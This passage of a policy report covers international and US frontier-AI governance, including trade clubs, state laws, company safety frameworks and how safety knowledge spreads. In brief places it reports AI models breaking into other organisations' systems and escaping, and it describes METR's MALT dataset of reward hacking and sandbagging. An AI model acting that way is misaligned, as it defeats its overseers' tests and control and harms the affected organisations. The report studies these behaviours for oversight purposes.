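World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit discrimination between foreign suppliers, but they allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect life or health and for action a government considers necessary for its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues concluded that the proposed bans would probably be lawful, but noted a debate over whether trade agreements cover AI at all.

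To decide whether a ban is necessary, a WTO panel would consider how important the ban's aim is, how much the ban contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. The panel would also ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues thought the severity of the risks would count heavily in the ban's favour, and that the ban would probably pass if it followed agreed international standards and reduced the risks in practice.

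It is harder to show that a ban on whole countries is the least restrictive measure available. Members could instead test each company's model and admit the safe ones. That would restrict trade less, but it would also remove governments' reason to legislate.

A WTO dispute over shrimp shows the difficulty of tying trade access to a country's oversight. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the US had not certified as protecting sea turtles. One of its objections was that the ban excluded shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods solely because they came from an uncertified country's waters. The US then agreed to accept comparably effective foreign programmes, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules in 2001.

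An AI club would therefore have a better case if it accepted different national laws that achieved similar results and first negotiated with the countries it might exclude. It might also have to give careful companies in uncertified countries a way to gain access, which would weaken the pressure on their governments. A small club would find it harder to show that its standards were international.

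### Costs for poorer countries

A country needs skilled regulators even if it has only a few AI companies, so the cost of oversight (K) does not shrink in proportion to the economy. Suppose K is 40 for a rich country and 5 for a poor one, while the gain from access to the whole market (G) is 400 for the rich country and 10 for the poor one. The rich country joins once members hold more than 10% of the market, but the poor country waits until they hold more than 50% and could lose access to chips and models in the meantime.

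Trager and colleagues proposed lowering the cost by having the IAIO inspect companies for any government that asked. The government would still impose penalties but would not need to build its own technical agency. In the example, if these inspections cut K from 5 to 2, the poor country's threshold would fall from 50% to 20%. The IAIO could also lend experts and help spread safe AI technology.

A poor country might still have little say in the standards. Trager and colleagues wanted the IAIO's board to include countries without frontier developers. But they also suggested reserving seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, which might otherwise refuse to take part. Giving those countries more influence could make the system seem less legitimate to everyone else.

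### A club without the United States or China

Most leading developers are American or Chinese. If the US stayed out of an AI club, the club's members would have to ban American models. American developers would lose sales, but hospitals, banks and software companies in the member countries would lose tools they rely on. The aviation precedent is of limited help because the US can ban a small country's airlines with little inconvenience to American travellers, whereas an AI club would ban many of its own main suppliers. The US government can also withhold models, as its export order of June 2026 showed.

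Another obstacle, under the threshold formula, is that access to foreign markets is worth less to the US relative to its economy, because American developers can sell in a very large home market whatever their government decides. The club would have to offer the US something else, such as protection from dangerous foreign models or consistent rules for American companies abroad.

Trager and colleagues accepted that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. They proposed that willing countries could start without the rest and add members later. A smaller group could agree faster and share sensitive information more easily, and other countries might join the negotiations if they thought it would go ahead without them. But a small group has less legitimacy and, as the table shows, may never grow. Starting small is more promising if the founders have a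 large combined market or make something that outsiders badly need.

### Coalitions of states that use models

Countries can also try to influence developers without excluding anyone's products. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, focused on "deployer states", whose companies adapt and use models built elsewhere. These states can regulate their own companies fairly easily. Many local companies can build applications on an existing model, so power is less concentrated than in frontier development, and companies that follow the rules have a reason to report competitors that do not.

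Regulating a foreign developer is much harder for a single small country. Hacker and colleagues therefore suggested that deployer states form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each country's national body usually has one vote, whatever the size of its market.

A technical standard does not bind developers by itself, so the coalition would still need a large market whose law gives the standard force. The EU's AI Act does this for harmonised standards, so an international standard would first have to become a harmonised standard. If it did, countries outside the EU could help shape a rule that developers follow to sell in Europe.

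This would be easier to start than the IAIO because it needs no new organisation or import ban, but it would do less to change national laws. A country could vote for a demanding standard abroad and require nothing at home, and no member would penalise it. Influence would also be unequal even with equal votes, because large developers can afford to send more experts to drafting meetings. Hacker and colleagues conceded that other countries might struggle to match the EU's influence and that states would not all have an equal say.

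### Negotiations in late 2026

Several governments proposed international agreements on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. The proposals included two parts of the IAIO plan, common standards and independent checks. According to reports up to early December, none included the plan's third part, trade penalties for countries with weak oversight.

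The broadest call for oversight of frontier AI came from Finland and Norway in September. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission supported it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They wanted mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body that could set standards and verify compliance. The call is not binding and sets no technical thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

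Even if the signatories added an import ban, their combined market might be too small to attract other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung's lowest estimate of the EU's share of the world AI market is 15%. If the other signatories together added another 15%, the group would hold 30%, too little to attract a country that would join only for access to 40%.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate AI models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The IAIO, by contrast, would mainly examine governments. Canada based the proposal on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. On 3 December, Solomon called the need for the board urgent but did not confirm that governments would create it, according to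 Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The campaigners' open letter to EU leaders in November also asked the EU to support the board, according to Uuk.

Governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and ways to shut their systems down. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The declaration's stated aim of making AI "widely available to all" would be in tension with a plan to deny it to uncertified countries.

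Britain hopes to reach a wider agreement when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Its proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico report, said few people knew what form the compact would take. One official in that report suggested a "coalition of the willing", but the report also said Britain would need American and Chinese approval. If the compact needs both countries' approval, it is unlikely to penalise them for staying out of a safety system.

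The US government has opposed much weaker arrangements. In September, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). The US also declined to join the other six G7 countries in supporting a French proposal for a group to test advanced models and share information about incidents, according to *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (UA.News, 2026). France planned to return to the proposal in December. European officials hoped American policy might soften after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, according to Uuk.

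G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The scheme could still lead to a form of conditional access. It would resemble the export side of the IAIO plan if governments gave partners better access to models or chips and made partner status depend on safety oversight. If governments chose partners mainly for military or diplomatic reasons, a country could gain access without improving its safety laws.

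## How large markets gain from standards set elsewhere

A large market can benefit from another government's safety rules without joining a club or passing its own law. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, but Americans use models whose developers must meet the EU's and California's requirements. Regulators in Europe can read the safety documents that California makes developers publish, and lawmakers anywhere can see how a rule works before writing their own.

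### Safer products for users abroad

When a developer sells one version of a model everywhere, a fix it makes to comply with the AI Act also reaches American users, and the US government pays nothing for the supervision. A larger market gains more in total from the same fix. A fix worth $1 to each user is worth $10 million to a country with 10 million users and $200 million to one with 200 million.

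Europeans may gain most from California's rules on internal use. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must cover the risks from models it uses inside the company, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The EU's rules cover internal use only in some circumstances. Unreleased models can break into other systems, as in the July attack on Hugging Face, so precautions inside a Californian laboratory can protect people who have never used its products.

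American users gain nothing from a safeguard that a developer switches on only for European accounts. They may also gain little if a foreign rule addresses a different problem. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act concerns systemic risks at Union level, so a developer might satisfy it without studying how its model could disrupt an American election.

### Public documents and confidential reports

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to keep publishing safety information, which regulators elsewhere can use. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were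 involved. The EU's AI Office could compare these summaries with the confidential model reports it receives and ask the developer to explain any differences.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This makes the documents somewhat more reliable than voluntary announcements. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Foreign regulators who use the documents depend on the same weak checks.

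The most useful information is often confidential. Companies send incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks through a confidential portal, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign authorities. The federal government can therefore learn more from California's system than the EU can.

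Other readers will have to wait for the state's first anonymised report in 2027. A researcher who learned that developers had reported four incidents, for example, would still not know which safeguards failed. Companies that redact their published documents must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone else build one.

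### From SB 1047 to SB 53

US states are the best example of lawmakers using one another's experience. California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million, and to some cheaper models built on them.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 with broad support, but several prominent federal politicians from the state, including Nancy Pelosi, shared industry's concern about its effect on innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it could create a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

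Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders have ways to verify those disclosures. It also recommended a system for reporting harm after a model's release, and thresholds that lawmakers could change as the technology developed.

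SB 53 clearly borrowed from this report, because several of the law's findings repeat its principles almost word for word. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but the matching finding in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. They also left unsolved the problem Newsom had raised in his veto, since SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold and reserved its fuller duties for companies with high revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law.

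### What New York and Illinois borrowed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, and later amendments brought it closer to California's law. The table, based on CSIS's comparison and the text of SB 53, shows how much New York's law changed.

| Subject | Earlier versions of RAISE | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
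|---|---|---|---|
| Size test | $100 million in computing costs, with a lower test for some smaller models | Fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Deaths or injuries that count as catastrophic | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Loss of control as a listed risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Optional, but the company must describe its approach | Same as SB 53 |
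| Release of a model that poses too much risk | Forbidden | No direct ban | No direct ban |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |

The first four rows are good evidence of borrowing, because New York replaced its own provisions with California's after SB 53 became law. The fifth is weaker evidence, since industry opposition could have defeated a ban on risky releases even without California's example. In the last two rows, New York departed from California by keeping the shorter deadline and leaving out the whistleblower protections that California had adopted.

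Illinois used the same basic definitions as California but added the yearly audit that California had dropped. The idea may not have come from California, because Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering annual audits. California's audit clause appeared only in July, according to CSIS. SB 53 may still have helped Illinois by settling the definitions and disclosure duties, so that legislators could concentrate on the audit.

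These legislators learned mainly which provisions could survive industry opposition and a governor's veto, and could not yet know which ones made AI safer. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and the first Illinois audits will not begin until 2028. Until at least 2029, legislatures will probably be unable to tell whether audits find problems that company disclosures miss.

Political pressure can also stop a state from trying the next version of a standard. Utah's HB 286 used California's thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline, and added a child protection plan for large chatbots. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, told a panel in December that he would bring it back in the next session (Keith,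 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### What Congress has borrowed and might override

Members of Congress have borrowed from the state laws while trying to limit them. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS found that the draft's frontier chapter used the same main elements as the state bills. The draft also took the idea of independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check developers, from laws in Virginia and Connecticut. It would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze.

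In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which uses the states' 10^26 threshold. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Unlike the state laws, it would let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government would have to justify such an order if the developer challenged it, and a violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

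The bill would add less to public knowledge. It provides for confidential incident reports and exempts assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *HR 9925* (2026). Federal officials would learn more about developers' safety practices, but foreign regulators might not.

The main dispute is over pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration has since tried other approaches. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three, none of them a statute: a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court, a White House framework for legislation, and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission.

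As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. This would prevent experiments like the one Illinois is running with audits. In November, Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, which would override only weaker state laws. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15 days would no longer be enough.

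A federal floor would let states keep experimenting, but companies would still face different rules across the country. It could also lead to disputes over which law is stricter. For example, a state might require an audit every year but let the developer choose what the auditor sees, while the federal law required a more thorough audit every two years.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law, and Trahan had not released the full text of her revision. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 Senate seats will be four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, and President Trump could veto whatever they pass.

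### Why a large market might wait

A large market has less reason to pass its own rules if other governments' rules already protect its residents. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from something without helping to provide it.

Suppose a safety rule would be worth 100 a year to a large market and would cost it 40 a year. If there is no foreign rule, the market gains 60 by passing its own. Now suppose a foreign rule already provides 70 of the 100, because developers sell one version everywhere. A domestic rule would add only 30 and still cost 40, so the market does better by waiting. It gains 70 without bearing any cost, compared with 60 if it passes the rule.

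This saves the market 10 a year but leaves it dependent on the foreign rule. If the foreign government weakens that rule so that it delivers only 20 a year, the large market should now legislate, but that may take two years. During that time it receives 20 a year instead of the 60 it would have had under its own rule. The total loss of 80 cancels out eight years of savings.

The market's government also has no vote on the foreign rule and no right to see the evidence behind it. When the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, Americans stood to benefit from any improvements, but the companies' answers went to the Commission. American decisions can affect European regulators too, since a regulator that relies on documents published under SB 53 could lose them if Congress overrode the law.

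SB 53's provision on federal incident-reporting rules includes a safeguard against this kind of exposure. A developer that follows an accepted federal rule instead of California's must tell the state, and if it then breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. If the federal rule becomes too weak, the Office of Emergency Services must withdraw its acceptance, and California's reporting duty applies again. The provision covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports in California even if Congress required similar documents.

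There is little sign that the US government has held back because it counts on the EU. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws mainly because it thinks regulation slows American companies. The states passed their laws when the EU's rules already applied to most of the same developers. One explanation is that a domestic rule costs less if lawmakers can adapt an existing text and companies already keep the necessary records. In the example, the cost might fall from 40 to 25, which would make the rule worth passing for the extra benefit of 30, even while the foreign rule still worked.

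### Who pays for another government's rules

In the example, the foreign rule costs the large market nothing. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argued that this is not true for the United States. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, she pointed out that seven of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the EU's threshold for systemic risk are American, and only one is European. US chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones receive 0.03%. In her view, American companies therefore bear most of the cost of the Act, while Chinese competitors can spend their money on innovation.

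Her figures are market shares and maximum fines, which show who has to comply but not what compliance costs. A company that sells more in Europe has more to comply with but also earns more there. A Chinese developer would take on the same duties if it offered an equally capable model in the EU.

Nagrath also argued that a fine could far exceed the revenue from the AI product involved, because the EU calculates fines on worldwide revenue. Her example was Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and about $13 billion in projected annual revenue from AI. The 7% maximum she cited would be $19.7 billion, but it applies to banned uses of AI. For general-purpose models the maximum is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, which is less than Microsoft's AI revenue. That fine may still exceed its revenue from models alone, because the $13 billion includes computing infrastructure,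 though a company can avoid the fine by complying.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate relies on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity. It covers state AI laws in general, so it does not measure what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a frontier developer.

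Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, argued nearly the opposite, that work done for the EU could lower costs elsewhere if other regulators could use the same documents. He proposed a standard summary for each evaluation, stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, which hazards they covered and which statistical methods they used. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without ordering another.

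Christoph gave no cost figures, but invented ones can illustrate the saving. Suppose a full safety report costs $10 million and five jurisdictions each want one. Five separate reports would cost $50 million. If the developer could adapt the first report for the other four at $2 million each, the total would be $18 million. The saving disappears if each regulator insists on its own tests.

Several obstacles remain. Evaluation methods change faster than formal standards, and there are few qualified outside evaluators. The criteria for a serious incident were still partly unclear when Christoph wrote in February 2026, and he wanted the AI Office to publish a common reporting format before enforcement began that August. He also accepted that countries trying to build their own AI industries might prefer their own checks, even at a higher cost, because running them would develop expertise. His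 argument is therefore stronger for countries that mainly import AI than for the United States or for an EU that wants its own frontier developers.

The two arguments are compatible, because Nagrath was concerned with who pays for the first set of documents and Christoph with the cost of reusing them. If American companies already bear most of the cost of the EU's rules, a US law that accepted the same documents would add relatively little to their expenses and would let US regulators see the results.

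## How safety knowledge spreads, compared with regulated products

A developer can use a safety method from another country even if it sells nothing there. In 1959, the Swedish carmaker Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and let its competitors copy it. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), US law did not require seat belts in new passenger cars until nine years later, and three-point belts took decades to become the norm. Ford had already offered belts as a $9 extra in 1956 and gained little from them. American carmakers could copy Volvo's design despite Sweden's small market, but they expected safety to sell badly.

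### From discovery to continued use

AI safety methods can spread in the same way. METR's *Featured Research* describes MALT, a dataset METR has published with examples of behaviour that can spoil a safety test. These include reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately performs badly. Researchers first had to discover these behaviours, but a developer in any country can now use the public examples to check whether its own monitoring software would catch them.

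Copying the files is easier than putting them to use. The examples come from particular models doing particular tasks, so the developer should also collect some from its own model, and its engineers have to decide which ones count as cheating. To make the check part of its safety practice, the developer then has to repeat it for every new model and act on the results, not just run it once for a research paper.

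To get this far, a developer needs skill, computing power, access to models and willingness to pay. A test of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, for example, may need biologists to write the questions and volunteers to attempt the tasks. Outside researchers may also need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which only the developer can give them.

A rich company can still decide not to fund safety work. Arbel wrote that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

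### How knowledge differs from a regulated product

A country can set conditions that a product must meet before it enters the market. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters, tells American companies to assess their compliance with Korean law before they launch there. In an older example from Arbel, manufacturers in South Korea, Japan and China redesigned their products to qualify for US tax advantages for energy-efficient goods.

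A government cannot set such conditions for a method that anyone can read about.

| | Safety knowledge | Regulated product |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | A method, test or finding | A model or a service that uses it |
| Who can stop it | Whoever holds it, before publication; almost nobody afterwards | The government that controls the market, or the developer |
| Whether market size matters | Not for permission to copy | Yes, because a developer loses more by leaving a large market |
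| What makes the recipient act | An expected benefit greater than the cost of using the method | The prospect of sales, and of fines for breaking the rules |
| How others verify its use | They repeat the tests or inspect the company, if it lets them | A regulator demands documents or examines the model |
| How it fails | Developers ignore it, use it badly or copy only the wording | The developer leaves, makes a separate version or complies only on paper |

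Regulation and published safety research can each make up for a weakness of the other. A regulator can give developers a reason to test for sandbagging, but developers cannot comply well if nobody knows how to detect it. Publishing a good test solves that problem but doesn't give a reluctant developer a reason to run it.

### When publication and market access work together

Let B be the private benefit to a developer of using a safety method, A the value of any market access it gains by doing so, and C the cost of adopting the method. The developer adopts it if:

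B + A > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test is worth 10 to a developer because it prevents some costly accidents, but inventing and running it would cost 50. If another company publishes a working version, the cost falls to 15.

| Has someone published the test? | Access reward (A) | Benefit plus reward | Cost (C) | Does the developer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 10 | 50 | No |
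| No | 8 | 18 | 50 | No |
| Yes | 0 | 10 | 15 | No |
| Yes | 8 | 18 | 15 | Yes |

Publication also gives smaller markets more influence, because it lowers the access reward needed to persuade the developer to use the test from just over 40 to just over 5. If access to the whole world market were worth 100 to the developer, governments controlling just over 5% of that market could offer enough, instead of the more than 40% needed without publication.

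A law for one market can also produce knowledge that companies elsewhere can use. METR (2025) wrote a template for a company safety framework, based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and placed it in the public domain, so a developer with no European customers can copy it for free.

If the regulator checks only documents, however, companies that don't run the test can still get the access reward. In the example, suppose it costs the developer 2 to write a document falsely claiming that it runs the test. The developer then gains 6 from the false claim (8 − 2), but only 3 from running the test (10 + 8 − 15). If auditors can take away the whole reward when they discover a false claim, running the test pays better once they catch more than 37.5% of such claims.

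In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, similarly argued that governing frontier AI requires agreed standards, reasons for companies to follow them and evidence that they do. The evidence could come from a company's own disclosures, outside assessments and protected whistleblowers. He preferred a US federal law with fines, but also listed incentives that do not depend on a regulator controlling a large market, such as lower insurance premiums and the demands of investors or business customers.

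### The spread of company safety frameworks

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, and Anthropic was the first company to publish one, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These policies then inspired the promises companies made at the Seoul summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation.

Companies adapted the idea as they copied it. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, Google DeepMind's covered harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks, while Cohere's concentrated on risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only seven explained how the company would draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without that step, a company can follow its framework and still underestimate how dangerous a model is.

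Anthropic has also kept revising its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. A company that had written the policy only for publicity would have had little reason to revise it so often. But not every revision strengthened the policy, since version 3.0 weakened Anthropic's promise to pause.

The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks also show how much companies could still learn from one another. The 65 criteria came largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have scored 54%.

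The gap is more likely to exist because companies do not want the expense, or do not want anyone inside the company to have the power to delay a release, than because of secrecy or a lack of technical skill. Secrecy cannot explain it, since all these commitments were public. Lack of technical skill cannot explain much of it, since the gap was widest for governance, where measures such as appointing a risk officer do not require a scientific breakthrough. The median governance score was 20%, while the best commitments combined would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

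These scores measure promises, and a company's practice can be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues gave the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing test results but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. xAI had also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before finalizing it, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds.

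Model specifications, which describe how a developer wants its model to behave, have spread less than safety frameworks. OpenAI has published its specification since 2024 and lets anyone reuse the text. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found detailed specifications from only two of the nine developers it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had promised one. The EU's Code requires signatories to include a specification in their confidential model reports, so Google and Mistral AI may have written specifications without publishing them.

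### How well companies kept the Seoul commitments

In Seoul, companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish the thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

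| Stage | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the commitments | 20 |
| Had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025 | 12 |
| Set capability thresholds in it | 9 |
| Set conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Had weakened or dropped a promise to pause unilaterally by mid-2026 | At least 4 |

The third and fourth rows come from METR's comparison. A company without capability thresholds may have defined intolerable risk in some other way, so the third row could understate how many companies kept that part of the promise.

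Eight signatories had not published a frontier framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

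The four companies in the last row are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute found that some of them had made pausing depend on what their competitors do. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which had no exception for a company whose competitors don't pause. Stelling and colleagues warned that companies that measure risk relative to one another could all lower their standards together.

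There is less evidence that companies have changed their practices, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in their frameworks. Outsiders cannot confirm this without access to internal records.

The results are roughly what the adoption condition predicts. Signing brought companies good publicity and required little of them, while publishing a framework required somewhat more. A company that promised to stop development could lose its place in the market, and no government offered market access in return for keeping the promise. But the Future of Life Institute found that leading companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the US approached.

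### Chinese frameworks

None of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, had published a framework as of November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Z.ai had not published one as of June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework.

Yet China Daily reported that 17 Chinese companies had made similar promises at home by joining voluntary commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China. METR lists an article describing how these mirror the Seoul commitments. The resemblance is a sign that the ideas reached China, although the companies gained no foreign market access by adopting them.

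In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also develops models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the most detailed Chinese framework. It defines "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that a model could contribute to such an outcome. Assessors set the lines by considering where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it and which capabilities would make the harm possible. Models below the yellow lines can go into routine use with monitoring, while those that cross a yellow line need stronger safeguards and a more controlled release.

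In February 2026, the laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used the framework to assess the risks of current models and tested ways to reduce them. The report had reached version 1.5, which suggests continued use. This is better evidence of practice than a promise, but it would be stronger evidence if the framework stopped a developer from releasing a model.

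Some Chinese developers may be changing their practices without publishing a framework, and a count of published frameworks would miss these changes. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3. In October, it reported curbs on offensive hacking for Moonshot AI's Kimi.

It is harder to tell where such changes come from. Chinese regulation is again a possible cause. The second version of the government's AI safety governance framework discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. Chinese developers could therefore have learned from foreign companies, responded to their own government, or both.

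Concordia AI also tests models directly. Its monitoring platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. The tests cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. This suggests that developers adopt some kinds of safety knowledge faster than others, possibly because a company can copy a filter for dangerous requests fairly easily, whereas researchers still disagree about how to keep control of a highly capable model.

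### Shared tools and joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to study and test advanced AI. In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing models. METR later built its own open-source platform, Hawk, on Inspect's code, which is evidence that Inspect is used in practice. METR did not need British permission or customers in Britain to do this.

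Joint tests can pass on skills that a toolkit cannot. In November 2024, the British and American institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two teams working on the same model can compare how they phrased the questions, how hard they tried to get round the safeguards and why their results differed. But an institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, though it can download Inspect without it. Published results also do not show whether the developer changed the model because of what the institutes found.

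China has been less able to take part as an equal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was a network of existing organisations that mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

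Chinese experts take part in AI safety research. The steering committee for Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on that research, included researchers from Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, as well as Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The members contributed as individuals, so their agreement does not commit any government or company to using the methods.

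Mutual recognition of tests would link this shared knowledge to market access, giving developers a commercial reason to use the shared methods. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a group on AI safety under China's national cybersecurity standards committee. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

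### Knowledge that does not travel freely

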